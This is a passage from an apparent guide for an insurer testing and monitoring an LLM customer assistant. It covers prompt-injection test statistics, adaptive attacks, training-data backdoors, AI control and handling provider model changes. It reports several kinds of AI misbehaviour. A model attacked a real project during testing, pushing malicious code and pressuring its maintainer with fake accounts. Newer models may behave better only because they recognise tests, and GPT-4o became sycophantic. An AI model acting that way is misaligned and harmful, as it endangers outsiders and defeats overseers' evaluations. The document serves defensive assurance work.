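Schnabl and colleagues report that the enclave cost 2.2 times as much as ordinary processors and 21.7 times as much as a graphics processor. But by the prices in the table, the enclave cost about 48 times as much as the graphics processor, and the 21.7 figure matches the run without an enclave. At under two tokens a second, a customer would wait about a minute for a short paragraph.

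Most of that overhead comes from running a language model without a graphics processor, not from attestation. Cai and colleagues ran a similar small Llama model on an NVIDIA H100, a graphics processor with its own secure mode. With 64 simultaneous requests, the secure mode reduced total output by about 3% and lengthened the wait for the first word from 68 to 79 milliseconds. Both tests used a model small enough for one processor, but the largest models need many processors working together. In 2025, Schnabl and colleagues noted that the secure mode did not yet support this.

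The insurer would still have to trust the company that makes the hardware. In the prototype, Amazon both makes the hardware and owns the machines. If the insurer's reseller also makes the enclave, its attestation is one part of the company vouching for another, although that is still harder to fake than a name in a log. Researchers have also broken into enclaves, for example by tampering with memory. Running the audit on several makers' hardware would let each party choose which maker to trust, but it would give an attacker more places to steal the weights from.

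Attestation also can't fix an inadequate test. The hardware will sign the auditor's benchmark result even if the benchmark doesn't test for prompt injection.

### What the insurer can buy

Amazon sells enclaves, and Intel and AMD build comparable protection into their processors, as does NVIDIA in its Hopper and Blackwell graphics processors. An insurer that runs an open-weight model on rented machines could use these products to build an attested service, though it would need specialist engineers. The insurer can already verify the model's files itself, so the main benefit would be evidence that the cloud company can't read customers' conversations.

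For a closed model, the provider and the reseller have to set up the attestation. In 2025, Cai and colleagues identified this as the main obstacle, because providers need the right hardware and must be willing to offer the service. Even if the reseller publishes a general page about confidential computing, the manager should assume it doesn't offer attestation until it produces a signed statement for the exact interface the assistant calls, along with a hash of the weights that the insurer can compare with the provider's.

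Signed responses would be simpler. Wu and colleagues describe proposals in which the provider signs each response along with details of how the response was generated. If those details included the model version, the insurer's gateway could check the signature and reject any response the reseller had swapped or altered. The insurer would no longer have to trust the reseller about which model ran, though it would still have to trust the provider.

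## Testing the model and the system before relying on them

The insurer can learn a good deal about how the model behaves when a repair firm's estimate contains hidden instructions, even without the weights, by sending the assistant hostile documents and counting how often it follows the instructions in them. A signed record of which model answered a customer wouldn't show this. If the assistant passes every test, how much the insurer can rely on that result depends mostly on how many attempts the team made and how varied they were.

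### Writing the plan before the first attack

The platform team starts by turning each serious threat in the threat model into a claim that a test could disprove. "The assistant resists prompt injection" is too vague to test. The team might begin with three narrower claims.

| Claim | Attack set | Normal-use set | What counts as a successful attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| A document cannot make the model request another customer's policy | 300 estimates and letters with hidden instructions | 100 ordinary estimates and letters | A lookup request for any policy except the test customer's |
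| A customer cannot talk the assistant into revealing someone else's data | 300 hostile conversations | 100 customers asking about their own policies | Another customer's details in the reply |
| A document cannot change what the assistant says about cover | 300 documents with instructions to misstate the cover | 200 ordinary questions about cover | An answer that contradicts the policy wording |

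The team needs the normal-use set because an assistant that refused every request would pass all the attack tests. The set also has to be large enough that an assistant below the pass mark is unlikely to pass by chance. With 200 questions and a pass mark of 95%, an assistant that is right 93% of the time would still pass about once in six runs.

The tests should run on a separate copy of the assistant, with invented customers and no connection to real systems. The risk of testing with real connections became clear in July 2026, when Claude Mythos 5 attacked a real software project while the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) was testing its hacking abilities. The model submitted malicious code and created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), AISI had deliberately enabled internet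 access, the cyber safeguards were off, and the model went beyond the test's scope in nine of 43 runs. The insurer's assistant has far fewer tools, but a test copy with a working email connection could still send a fake claim to a real repair firm.

Invented customers also make scoring easier. If each has a unique policy number and an unusual street name, a short program can search the replies and the lookup log for these details. The program will miss a policy number that the model spells out in words, so someone should read a sample of the replies it counted as harmless.

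The third claim needs more judgement, and the team may want a second AI model to grade the answers. *Security Assurance in the Age of Generative AI* (Grzelak, Olive and Pande) suggests this for Google's kind of testing, but warns that a hostile input can reach the second model through the first model's reply. A claims handler should therefore check some of the grades.

Before the first run, the team writes down the versions of the model, system prompt and document collection, the filters in use, the setting that controls how random the answers are, the number of attempts, the pass marks and how it will treat errors. For example, if the reseller's service times out on 40 hostile documents, the team should rerun those tests rather than count them as attacks the assistant resisted. Sending the dated plan to the auditor before the run shows that nobody changed the pass marks afterwards.

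The auditor will want to replay the tests later, but a hosted model may answer the same question differently, and the provider may have withdrawn the tested version by then. If the team saves every input, retrieved passage, model reply and lookup request, the auditor can work without the model, scoring the saved replies again and feeding them back through the orchestration software to see whether it blocks the same lookups. Rerunning a few attacks on the live model is a weaker check, because if 2% of attacks work, all 20 attacks in a fresh sample will fail about two-thirds of the time.

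### Testing the model and the whole assistant

Suppose the model requests a stranger's policy in 9 of the 300 document tests, and the orchestration software refuses all nine requests. The model failed 3% of the tests, but the assistant never opened a policy it shouldn't have. The report should include both results. The assistant's result determines whether the version meets the insurer's requirement, and the model's failure rate shows how much the insurer depends on the permission check. If an engineer later widened the lookup's permissions, those nine requests would succeed.

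The permission check is ordinary software, so it gives the same result every time for the same input. Grzelak and colleagues recommend putting fixed rules of this kind around a model because engineers can test them separately and predictably. A few dozen tests, covering each type of account and request, can give strong evidence about the check but would give little about the model. Grzelak and colleagues point out that repeated good results are weaker evidence about a model than about conventional code, and that testing a sample of inputs cannot rule out bad behaviour on a different, maliciously written input.

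Testing the parts separately isn't enough, because some weaknesses arise only when they work together. For example, the permission check may cover the policy lookup but not the document search, so an honest customer who asks about water damage could receive information from a neighbour's claims file. Each part would still pass its own test, because the search found a relevant passage, the model summarised it accurately, and the lookup never ran. Only a test of the whole assistant, with its real permissions and a realistic set of documents, would reveal the leak.

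Tests of the model alone are still useful early on, when the insurer is choosing between providers and hasn't built the rest.

### What 300 clean attempts prove

Suppose instead that the model never requests a stranger's policy in the 300 tests. If each attempt succeeds with probability $p$, independently of the others, the probability of no success in $n$ attempts is $(1-p)^n$. The team looks for the rate at which such a clean result would have only a 5% chance:

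$$(1-p)^{300} = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/300} \approx 0.0099$$

The team can therefore say with 95% confidence that the rate is below about 1%, because at any higher rate fewer than one run in twenty would come out clean. As a shortcut, the limit is roughly 3 divided by the number of attempts, since the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3.

| Attempts, none successful | Upper limit on the success rate (95% confidence) |
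|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
| 50 | 5.8% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

As the first row shows, an assistant that gave in to a quarter of all attacks could still survive ten of them.

Even 1% may be too high. If 200 hostile documents reached the assistant in a year and each had a 1% chance of working, the chance that at least one worked would be 87%. The true rate may be much lower than the limit, but the test gives no evidence of that.

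With one success in 300 attempts, the limit rises to about 1.6%. One success in 473 would keep it just under 1%, but running another 173 attempts after seeing the first result would invalidate the calculation, because the team adds attempts only when it dislikes the result.

Comparing two versions takes more work. Suppose hidden instructions succeed 2% of the time on the current model, and the insurer wants to notice if the rate on a new version is 5%. It accepts a 5% chance of a false alarm and wants an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of this size. The standard formula for the number of attempts on each version is:

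$$n = \frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,[\,0.02 \times 0.98 + 0.05 \times 0.95\,]}{(0.05-0.02)^2} \approx 585$$

The 1.96 comes from the false-alarm rate and the 0.84 from the 80%. The square brackets contain the random variation expected in the two sets of results, and the denominator is the square of the difference the team wants to detect. With 100 attempts per version, the team would notice the change about one time in five. Distinguishing 1% from 2% would take about 2,300 attempts per version, which is probably more than an insurer can write by hand.

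### Why 300 attempts may count as 30

All these figures assume that the attempts are independent. Suppose the team wrote 30 hostile documents and ran each ten times. If the model nearly always responds to the same document in the same way, the repeat runs add almost no information, and the team effectively has only 30 results. The limit is then nearly 10% instead of 1%.

Most cases lie somewhere between. If $m$ is the number of runs per document and $\rho$ measures how alike those runs are, from 0 for unrelated to 1 for identical, the effective number of attempts is

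$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(m-1)\rho}$$

With 300 attempts, ten runs per document and $\rho = 0.5$, this gives about 55 effective attempts and a limit of about 5.3%. The team can't estimate $\rho$ from a run with no successes, because every result is the same. It should report the number of distinct documents beside the number of attempts, and write new documents before rerunning old ones.

A document with only a few words changed doesn't count as new. If all 300 documents use the same trick with different names and dates, a model that resists it once will probably resist it every time, and the test provides little evidence about other tricks.

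A real attacker violates the assumption more seriously. The formulas treat attacks as random draws from a fixed collection, but a fraudster whose first estimate fails will change it and try again. Each attempt then depends on the last, and the success rate can rise as the attacker learns.

### Fixed tests and adaptive attackers

*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection, using attacks adapted to each one. The papers introducing most of these defences had reported attack success rates near zero. Some of the attacks used programs that repeatedly proposed a text, scored the result and improved on it. The researchers also ran a competition with more than 500 human participants. The adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences.

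Two of the defences make trusted instructions stand out from the rest of the text. A standard set of fixed attacks had a success rate as low as 1% against them, while an automated search succeeded more than 95% of the time. Against a model trained to resist injected instructions, the success rate rose from 2% to 96%. The best of four filters that screen text for attacks still let 71% through. Nasr and colleagues nevertheless consider filters useful against unsophisticated attackers, who may be most of those an insurer faces.

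These attackers had plenty of computing power, and their search against the filters received each filter's confidence score as feedback. A fraudster would have neither advantage, so the results don't predict how often the insurer's customers will succeed, but they show that a low success rate for a fixed set of attacks is poor evidence of what a determined attacker could do.

The rates look much lower in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026). In the public competition it describes, 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models in 41 invented scenarios. Every model was vulnerable, with attack success rates from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Both models are now several releases old.

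The two studies measure success differently. Dziemian and colleagues divided successes by all attempts, including the many failures on the way to a working attack. Nasr and colleagues mostly reported how often a whole search ended in success. Even if a model resists 199 out of 200 attempts, almost anyone who can keep trying for a few days can still break it.

Even within the competition, the success rate depends on what counts as an attempt. The 8,648 successful attacks were 3.2% of all attempts but 12.8% of those that participants submitted for judging. In most scenarios an attack also had to stay hidden from the user, so a harmful action didn't count if the model mentioned it in its reply, although the insurer would count it. On the other hand, participants could see the conversation and knew which action to aim for, which made their task easier than a real attacker's.

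The insurer needs both kinds of test. A fixed suite is good for comparing versions of the assistant because the attacks stay the same. A success rate means little for the outside testers' five days of adaptive attacks. It is more informative to record how many hours passed before the first success, what the testers knew about the defences, and which attack worked. Nasr and colleagues advise giving human testers full details of the defences, because a test that relies on the attacker's ignorance is no longer valid once an attacker learns how the defences work.

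### Triggers that no tester will guess

A backdoor planted in training is a much harder problem. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, trained models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters on data that included poisoned documents. About 250 of these documents were enough to plant a backdoor at every model size, although the largest dataset was more than 40 times the size of the smallest. The largest models on sale today are far bigger than those in the experiment, so the same number might not work on them. But the result is evidence against the argument that a large volume of training data dilutes any poison.

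Suppose the trigger is a sequence of three words from a vocabulary of 10,000, which allows a trillion possible sequences. If the insurer tried a million of them at random, it would have a one in a million chance of finding the right one. The calculation for 300 clean attempts would still be correct, because ordinary text almost never sets off the backdoor. But it would be useless against the person who planted the trigger, who doesn't choose words at random and would succeed nearly every time.

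More testing won't solve this, but the insurer can limit the damage by making sure that the software around the model refuses access to a stranger's policy, whatever the model requests.

### Models that recognise a test

Tests also mislead if the model behaves differently when it suspects it is being tested. After the July incident, AISI built 100 simulated hacking exercises to measure how often models would attack outsiders unconnected to the task. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly et al., 2026) reports that Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60% of runs, compared with 0.3% for Mythos 5.1 and zero for Claude Opus 5.5.

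This looks like a large improvement. Opus 5.5 had 300 runs, so the shortcut would put its rate below about 1%, though the runs weren't fully independent because they were three repeats of 100 scenarios. However, the newer Anthropic models were much more likely to suspect that they were being tested for alignment, meaning whether they act as intended and respect limits. Mythos 5 raised this possibility in only 2% of runs. Järviniemi and colleagues say they can't confidently credit the lower attack rates to better alignment, because the newer models may have recognised the test.

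A model that recognises a test can also behave worse than it would in real use. GPT-6 Astra attempted to deliver malicious code in 32% of runs, but in 89% of runs it stated in its reasoning that its tool results were made up. It might be more careful when it believes that real people are involved. Järviniemi and colleagues still advise evaluators to take bad behaviour seriously in such cases, because Mythos 5 had wrongly described real people as simulated during the incident.

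This research depended on access to the models' full reasoning. The insurer usually receives only the reply, so it can't count how often the model's reasoning mentions a possible test. It can make its tests harder to recognise by copying the style, spelling mistakes and timing of real customers' messages and by mixing attacks with ordinary questions. That should help, but the insurer can't measure how much.

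Asking the model how it would behave is no substitute for testing it. When Järviniemi and colleagues replayed the incident with 16 added clarifications, such as that the maintainer was a real person, Mythos 5 generally said when asked that an attack would cause harm, but it continued the attack in every run. With an additional section telling it not to attack, it still did so in 3 of 25 runs. An assistant's promise never to open another customer's policy is therefore not worth filing as evidence for the insurer.

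### Whether behavioural tests can support the claims regulators want

Seth and Sankarapu make a general argument from these limits. Laws and frameworks on AI increasingly call for evidence that a model lacks certain properties, such as hidden objectives. As with backdoors, a model with a hidden objective can pass its behavioural tests, so no number of them can establish that the objective is absent. Seth and Sankarapu call assurance "fragile" when the evidence doesn't support the claim or when no independent party can check it, even if the claim is true.

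A review of 21 laws, frameworks and similar documents concluded that none fully matches its claims to the access that outside verifiers have. The review involves a lot of judgement, and it checked only four of the 21 against the original legal text. Its logical point doesn't depend on how many of the documents fall short.

They still consider behavioural tests sufficient to show that a model has a capability, or to set bounds on bias and robustness. Nasr and colleagues' results are a reason to treat the claim about bounds with care. A test can bound how often a stated set of attacks succeeds, but that bound doesn't cover attacks designed later.

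One reply is that regulators of aircraft and medical devices also rely on tests and probabilities, without proof that nothing can go wrong. Seth and Sankarapu answer that physics or chemistry limits the conditions in which these products operate, and that engineers understand their failures much better. This is a fair answer for hidden objectives, but it also suggests that regulators should ask for less. Seth and Sankarapu accept that some regulators deliberately require a sound process because certainty is unattainable.

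The better reply, at least for a deployer, is to make a claim about the system instead of the model. Researchers on AI control design the system around a model to stay safe even if the model has a harmful objective. If the lookup returns only the logged-in customer's policy, the insurer doesn't have to show that its model has no hidden objective. It has to show that the permission check works and can't be bypassed, which it can test. Seth and Sankarapu regard control as a complement to their own proposal, because laws often concern the model itself.

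Control works less well for the assistant's advice, because permission checks can't detect a fluent but deliberately wrong answer about burst pipes. The insurer could have the software quote the policy wording beside each answer, or send disputed questions to a person, but some risk would remain.

Seth and Sankarapu would add evidence from inside the model. For example, a verifier could train a simple classifier on the model's internal activity to detect deception, working in a secure enclave to keep the weights secret. They describe these methods as immature and propose a voluntary pilot. An insurer using a hosted model couldn't run these methods.

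### Who should do the testing

Provision 5.2.5-2.1 recommends independent testers with technical skills relevant to the AI system, but ETSI doesn't say how independent they must be. The engineers who wrote the system prompt are the wrong people to attack it, because they will mostly try attacks they have already defended against. They can still build and run the fixed test suite if someone else sets the pass marks and reviews the failures.

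Skill matters as much as independence. Dziemian and colleagues found that a few skilled participants had a disproportionate influence on their results. In one comparison by Nasr and colleagues, automated search broke 69% of the selected cases, while the human participants together broke all of them. An insurer that hires two people for a week won't match several hundred competitors, so it should choose the two carefully. A firm with long experience of testing websites may never have attacked a language model, so the insurer should ask to see anonymised findings from tests of similar assistants.

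The provider can make the same five days much more productive. Three kinds of help would be worth requesting, along with the contractual permission to test:

- **A record of blocked requests.** If the provider's filter stopped 280 of the 300 hostile documents, the model itself faced only 20, and the result says little about what happens when an attack gets past the filter.
- **Known weaknesses.** Testers who start from the provider's own findings don't spend the first two days rediscovering them.
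- **A test account with fewer safeguards.** AISI ran its tests with the cyber safeguards off. Few commercial customers will get that, but some may get a setting that turns off one filter at a time.

The insurer can also ask whether the provider took part in the prompt injection competition. The organisers gave each participating company the data from attacks on its own models, so the company could run the same attacks on newer versions and share the success rates.

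Without that help, the insurer might download the 95 attacks that the organisers published. The organisers had picked attacks that worked on an open-weight Qwen model and failed on every closed model in the competition, so another closed model would probably get a perfect score. The formula would then put the success rate below about 3%, but the insurer could have largely predicted that result before running the test. The organisers also offer to run their full collection of 2,679 attacks on request, which would be a much harder test.

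## Keeping the assurance valid when the provider changes something

Suppose the assistant passes every test on 1 December, and the provider loosens an input filter on 8 December. The test report still accurately describes the system as it was on 1 December, but customers are now using a different one. Evidence goes out of date like this because each piece describes particular components at a particular time.

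Tests of the permission check remain valid when the model changes, because the check is the insurer's own software. But the success rate of attacks that use hidden instructions depends on the model, the filters around it and any instructions the provider adds, so a change to any of these can make the measured rate worthless. The rate also becomes outdated when nothing changes, because attackers invent new techniques.

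### What can change upstream

In the table, serving software means the programs and machines that run the model.

| What changes | How the insurer would probably learn of it | Provisions that need fresh evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | Retirement notice, changelog, new name in the gateway's log | 5.1.2-2, 5.2.3-3, 5.2.3-4 |
| Instructions the provider adds | Notice under the contract, jump in the number of input tokens | 5.1.2-2, 5.1.3-1.1, 5.2.4-3 |
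| Safety filters | Notice under the contract, more or fewer refusals | 5.1.2-2, 5.1.3-1.1 |
| Serving software | Incident report afterwards, odd answers | 5.4.2-2, 5.4.2-4 |
| Subcontractors | Reseller's list or notice | 5.1.2-7, 5.2.1-4, 5.3.1-1 |
| Terms | Email, comparison with the saved copy | 5.2.2-6, 5.3.1-1 |
| Availability | Retirement notice, failed requests | 5.2.1-3, 5.2.1-3.1, 5.2.2-5 |

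ETSI asks little of providers when they change a model. It recommends that developers treat major updates as new versions and test them again (5.4.1-2), and that they help operators evaluate model changes, for example through preview access (5.4.1-3). It requires neither, and it doesn't define "major". The insurer must tell customers before it updates the model (5.2.3-4), but it can't do so if it hasn't been told about the change.

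The insurer may also miss notices because it buys through a reseller. OpenAI notifies affected customers by email and in its documentation, but the insurer isn't its customer. The platform team should therefore keep a watch list of web pages: the retirement schedules of both the provider and the reseller, the reseller's terms and list of subcontractors, and the provider's changelog. OpenAI's *Changelog* lists new models and features, but upcoming retirements are on a separate page, so the team needs to watch both. A short script can save each page daily and flag any differences.

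### Floating names and snapshots

A floating name, such as "gpt-5-mini", refers to whichever version the provider currently chooses. A model snapshot has a date in its name, such as "gpt-5-mini-2025-08-07", and the provider says it won't alter that version. An insurer that uses a snapshot can decide when to change models, until the provider retires that snapshot.

The date in a model's name matters more than the label "snapshot". In *Deprecations*, OpenAI calls "chatgpt-4o-latest" a model snapshot, although a name ending in "latest" doesn't identify a fixed version.

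A team may be tempted to return to floating names when a model version is retired. OpenAI is due to shut down gpt-5-mini-2025-08-07 on 11 December 2026. In *Clarification needed*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, a customer asked whether the floating name would keep working, which model it would then refer to, and whether switching to it was a safe way to migrate. Switching wouldn't be safe for the insurer even if every request kept working, because a model without a passing test report could start answering customers overnight.

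Anthropic gives at least 60 days' notice before it retires a publicly released model, according to its *Model deprecations* page. An older version of the page, *Model Deprecations*, gave at least six months' notice, qualified by a footnote, and guaranteed access until a set date at least a year after launch. Because Anthropic has already shortened its notice period, the insurer's contract should fix the period.

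OpenAI's actual notice has varied a lot. The first two rows below come from its late-2025 announcements, and the third from a 2026 version of its *Deprecations*.

| Model | Notice | Shutdown | Days |
|---|---|---|---|
| codex-mini-latest | 17 November 2025 | 16 January 2026 | 60 |
| chatgpt-4o-latest | 18 November 2025 | 17 February 2026 | 91 |
| Older GPT Image models | 2 June 2026 | 1 December 2026 | 182 |

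Second-hand news of model retirements needs checking. The forum post *Deprecation notice* passed on an OpenAI email about shutdowns over the following three to six months. The post now carries a correction because the embedding model text-embedding-3-small was staying after all. An insurer that believed the first version might have started re-embedding its whole document collection with a new model.

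A reseller's retirement date for a model can differ from the provider's. Snowflake's *Cortex model deprecations for May 2026* said the data company planned to end access to Claude Opus 4 on 1 May 2026. On Anthropic's interface, the model was due to last until 15 June, according to *Anthropic Claude model deprecations on June 15, 2026*, a warning to customers from the automation platform Make. A Snowflake customer who watched only Anthropic's schedule would have lost the model 45 days earlier than expected. Anthropic tells customers of cloud platforms to check which dates apply to them instead of relying on an email. The cloud company DigitalOcean says it may adjust its notice periods to match the schedules of providers such as Anthropic and OpenAI. Once DigitalOcean retires a model, every request to that model returns an error.

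### Two changes behind an unchanged name

On Friday 25 April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o in ChatGPT, and the model began to flatter users and agree with them far too readily. A week later, OpenAI explained in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* that its automated tests and a trial with a small number of users had looked good. Some expert testers had felt that something was slightly off, but none of the tests that decided the release measured sycophancy. OpenAI changed the system prompt late on Sunday to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. OpenAI had made five major updates to the model's personality and helpfulness in about a year, all under the name GPT-4o.

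If the assistant had used a floating name that received this update, the insurer might not have caught it with its fifty weekly questions. A Monday run would have fallen within the four days, but a Thursday run would have missed them. The wording of the questions matters too. "Does my policy cover gradual damp?" would probably have got the usual answer, while the flattery would have appeared in reply to a customer who insists, "My neighbour's policy covers gradual damp, so mine obviously does too." About ten of the fifty questions should come from customers who are confidently wrong.

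A snapshot protects the insurer against new weights, but the filters and serving software around them can still change. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (September 2025) describes three infrastructure faults that made Claude's answers worse during August and early September.

| Fault | Start | Extent |
|---|---|---|
| Some requests for Claude Sonnet 4 went to servers set up for much longer inputs | 5 August | 0.8% of requests at first, 16% in the worst hour on 31 August |
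| A wrong setting produced stray text, such as Thai characters in English answers | 25 August | Opus 4.1, Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 on Anthropic's own interface |
| An error in the software that prepares code for the chips sometimes dropped the likeliest next word | 25 August | Claude Haiku 3.5, possibly some other models |

None of these faults involved a new model, so a customer's log would have contained the same snapshot name throughout. Anthropic's evaluations missed the problem, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. The third fault appeared or disappeared depending on unrelated conditions, such as whether engineers had enabled debugging tools.

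The insurer would have had little chance of noticing the first fault. On Amazon's platform, misrouted requests peaked at 0.18% of Sonnet 4 traffic. If each of fifty questions had that chance of being misrouted, the probability of at least one going to the wrong server would be $1-0.9982^{50}$, or about 9%. With a misrouting rate of 0.8%, the probability would be 33%, and with a rate of 16%, at least one misrouted question would be almost certain. Even if a question were misrouted, someone would still have to recognise the answer as worse.

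Stray characters are much easier to detect, because a program can check every live reply for an alphabet that appears in neither the question nor the retrieved documents. The second fault didn't affect other companies' platforms, so an insurer using the model through a reseller would have avoided it, but the check takes almost no computing power.

The platform team can also monitor ordinary traffic. Sotiropoulos suggests tracking how many conversations need a person, because a rise can reveal gradual degradation. If 12% of 1,000 daily conversations normally go to the call centre, chance alone would rarely push that above 15%, so a day at 17% is worth investigating. The cause may be innocent, such as a storm. To narrow it down, the team can send the same questions to the provider's own interface. If the answers are bad there too, the reseller is probably not to blame.

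These checks would probably catch a large change within days, but a small fault in the serving software could last for months without the insurer noticing. It would depend on the provider to find and disclose the fault.

### A change procedure for the assistant

1. Anyone who receives a notice, sees an alarm or finds an unfamiliar model name in the gateway's log opens a change record the same day.
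2. Within one working day, the head of the platform team decides which row of the table below applies. If two rows could apply, the change gets the tests and the approvals from both.
3. The platform team runs the tests on the separate copy of the assistant and attaches the results to the record.
4. The person in the last column approves or rejects the change.
5. A new model version answers 5% of conversations for a week before it answers the rest. The old version stays ready until the provider retires it.

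| Change | What the insurer repeats | Who may release |
|---|---|---|
| New model version or new fallback model | Full evaluation suite and identity test, review of the new system card | Head of security |
| Filters or instructions the provider adds | All attack sets and normal-use sets | Head of security |
| Serving software, with the same model version | Fifty questions and identity test, then the full suite if the answers differ | Head of the platform team |
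| Subcontractors or terms | Due diligence on the affected subjects, check of the privacy notice | Supplier risk manager |

Minor versions of the model go through the same tests as major ones, with enough attempts to detect the difference in attack success rates that the insurer cares about.

Even 60 days' notice that a model is ending can leave little time to reverse a switch. Suppose the reseller announces on 5 January 2027 that the insurer's snapshot will end on 6 March. The replacement fails its first run of the test suite because it follows instructions in repair estimates too literally. The team adjusts the system prompt, and the replacement passes on 2 February. Sotiropoulos recommends giving users at least a month's notice of a model update. If the insurer waits until the replacement passes to tell customers, it can't follow this advice and switch before early March, which leaves almost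 no time to go back to the old version.

But the standard requires the insurer to communicate its intention to update, so the insurer can write to customers in the second week of January, before the tests finish. It can then make the switch on 16 February and still have 18 days to go back.

After 6 March the insurer can't go back at all. Provision 5.2.1-3.1 recommends that operators be able to restore a known good state. For the chatbot, Sotiropoulos lists backups of the system prompt, the searchable documents and their embeddings, and the details for reaching the model. The insurer can restore all of these, but it can't back up a hosted model. Its known good state therefore has an expiry date, which the recovery plan should include.

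Some changes arrive without warning, such as the urgent security fixes that the insurer's draft contract allows. After such a change, the team should run the fifty questions and the attacks on the policy lookup within 24 hours, and the full suite within a week. Any engineer on duty may switch off the lookup or the whole assistant without asking, but only the head of security may switch either back on.

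The change record should contain:

- the notice or alarm, with the time it arrived
- the old and new versions of everything that changed, as far as the insurer knows them
- the tests chosen, the results, and the reason for leaving any test out
- the name of the person who approved the release and the time it went live
- the notice to customers

An auditor can match the model names in the gateway's log against these records. For changes that don't affect the name, the auditor can sample ten alarms from the monitoring system and ask to see what the team did about each. A year without alarms would be suspicious, because ordinary variation should have set off a few.

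### When the model is no longer available

Sotiropoulos says that if an outside model becomes unavailable or unreliable, the chatbot's team should switch to a backup provider it has already connected, or to a model on its own machines. If the team can do neither, the chatbot should fall back on scripted messages or simple rules.

| Fallback | Main advantage | What the insurer has to prepare |
|---|---|---|
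| Backup provider | Answers of similar quality | A second contract and due diligence, a system prompt adapted to that model |
| Local open-weight model | No dependence on a model company's service | Machines, staff to secure them, a narrower set of tasks |
| Scripted answers | No model for an attacker to manipulate | Approved texts, enough call centre staff |

A backup model reached through the same reseller doesn't help if the reseller fails. It also doesn't help if the problem is a gateway that both models share, as it could have been for LiteLLM's users in October. The backup also needs its own passing report from the evaluation suite, renewed every three months, or the insurer will break its own requirement by switching to it in an emergency.

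A customer can lose access to a model for reasons unrelated to how well it works. On 27 February 2026, President Trump ordered US federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products. Anthropic had refused to let the Defense Department use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons, and the department moved to label the company a supply-chain risk. The Defense Department and some other agencies had six months to phase the products out, but others acted within days. Reuters reported that the State Department switched its internal chatbot to OpenAI's GPT-4.1, then nearly a year old, and that the health department directed staff to ChatGPT and Gemini. In late March, a federal judge in California temporarily blocked the order, and the litigation continued.

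Any evidence an agency held about Claude was as good on 28 February as the day before, but a government order meant the agency could no longer use the model. An EU insurer wasn't subject to that order, but it could still lose a model through a sanction, a court ruling or a dispute with the reseller, and a clause promising 60 days' notice wouldn't override any government's order. These risks are a reason to have a backup from a different provider and, if possible, under a different country's law. A local open-weight model is the easiest way to get both.

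Provision 5.2.2-5 requires the insurer to test its recovery plan. The platform team could do this twice a year by blocking the gateway's route to the reseller for an hour on a quiet morning. It should record how long the assistant took to detect the failure, how long customers waited, what share of conversations the fallback could finish, and whether the log showed which model answered. The call centre should take part, because if the assistant handles 1,000 conversations a day and scripted answers can finish only 300, the customers in the other 700 will need a person.

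A total failure is easy to handle because the gateway receives errors and can switch models automatically. The team should also rehearse an incident in which the model keeps answering but the answers are wrong, since someone then has to decide to switch. An organiser could secretly replace the model on the test copy with a much weaker one and time how long the staff take to notice and act. Afterwards the team should practise switching back to the main model, including checking that it is still the version they tested.

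### Continuous auditing under TS 104 008

Repeating tests by hand after every change is slow, and it relies on somebody noticing the change. ETSI's *Continuous Auditing Based Conformity Assessment for AI-enabled systems* (TS 104 008, 2026) describes how to automate much of this work. The organisation first compiles the requirements that apply to its system, then translates each broad requirement into something a program can measure.

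| Step | Example for the insurer's assistant |
|---|---|
| Quality dimension | Privacy |
| Risk | A reply reveals another customer's data |
| Requirement | No reply contains a policy number other than the logged-in customer's |
| Metric and threshold | Number of such replies, with a limit of zero |
| Measurement | A program compares every reply with the customer's record each night and after every release |

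An assessment can start on a schedule, after an update, or in response to a warning sign such as worse performance. Software then compares the results with the thresholds and produces a report, and the system's conformity status changes if a result falls outside them. Each measurement needs a set period for keeping its results and a description of its uncertainty, including any randomness in the AI system. If the measuring tool contains AI, the description has to cover that too.

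In one of ETSI's worked examples, a support assistant summarises customers' messages, and its answers and logs must contain no readable personal data. A program scans them every week and after each release, and the system passes if at most 0.5% of the items contain personal data. ETSI explains that a limit of zero is often impractical because the scanner raises false alarms.

This metric could hide a serious leak. Suppose the scan covers 1,000 replies and 9,000 log entries, and 40 of the replies reveal someone's personal data. The system passes with a rate of 0.4%, although 4% of replies leaked. More logging would lower the rate further without preventing any leaks. The insurer should measure replies separately, have a person check each alarm, and count every confirmed leak as a failure. Because the example scans only weekly, a leak could also continue for nearly seven days before the next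 scan, although ETSI says in its announcement of the specification that organisations can detect failures "in real time".

A deployer has difficulty with the parts of the system it doesn't run. ETSI lists the loaded model weights, configuration files, change logs and incident reports among the evidence for a system in operation, but for a hosted model, much of this belongs to the provider. ETSI's solution is a machine-readable "Assessment Interface" through which the insurer's software can request the supplier's own assessment results. The supplier can in turn query its suppliers, creating what ETSI calls a "chain of assurance".

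The specification is voluntary, so no provider has to offer such an interface. The insurer could ask for something modest, such as this invented response:

```json
{
  "model": "example-chat-2026-09-15",
  "weights_sha256": "41be07...",
  "filter_version": 14,
  "added_instructions_version": 6,
  "serving_build": "2026-11-30.2",
  "injection_test": {
    "date": "2026-12-01",
    "attempts": 4000,
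    "success_rate": 0.018,
    "threshold": 0.02
  }
}
```

The gateway could request this every hour and open a change record whenever a value changed. Version numbers don't show how a filter works, so the provider would disclose very little. The response would also have given customers a clue in August 2025, when Anthropic's software changed but the model's name didn't. However, it would still be only the provider's statement, and a provider that forgot to raise the filter's version number, or chose not to, would send the same response as before. The insurer should also insist on receiving the test result and the threshold, because "conformant" on its own depends on a limit that the provider set for itself.

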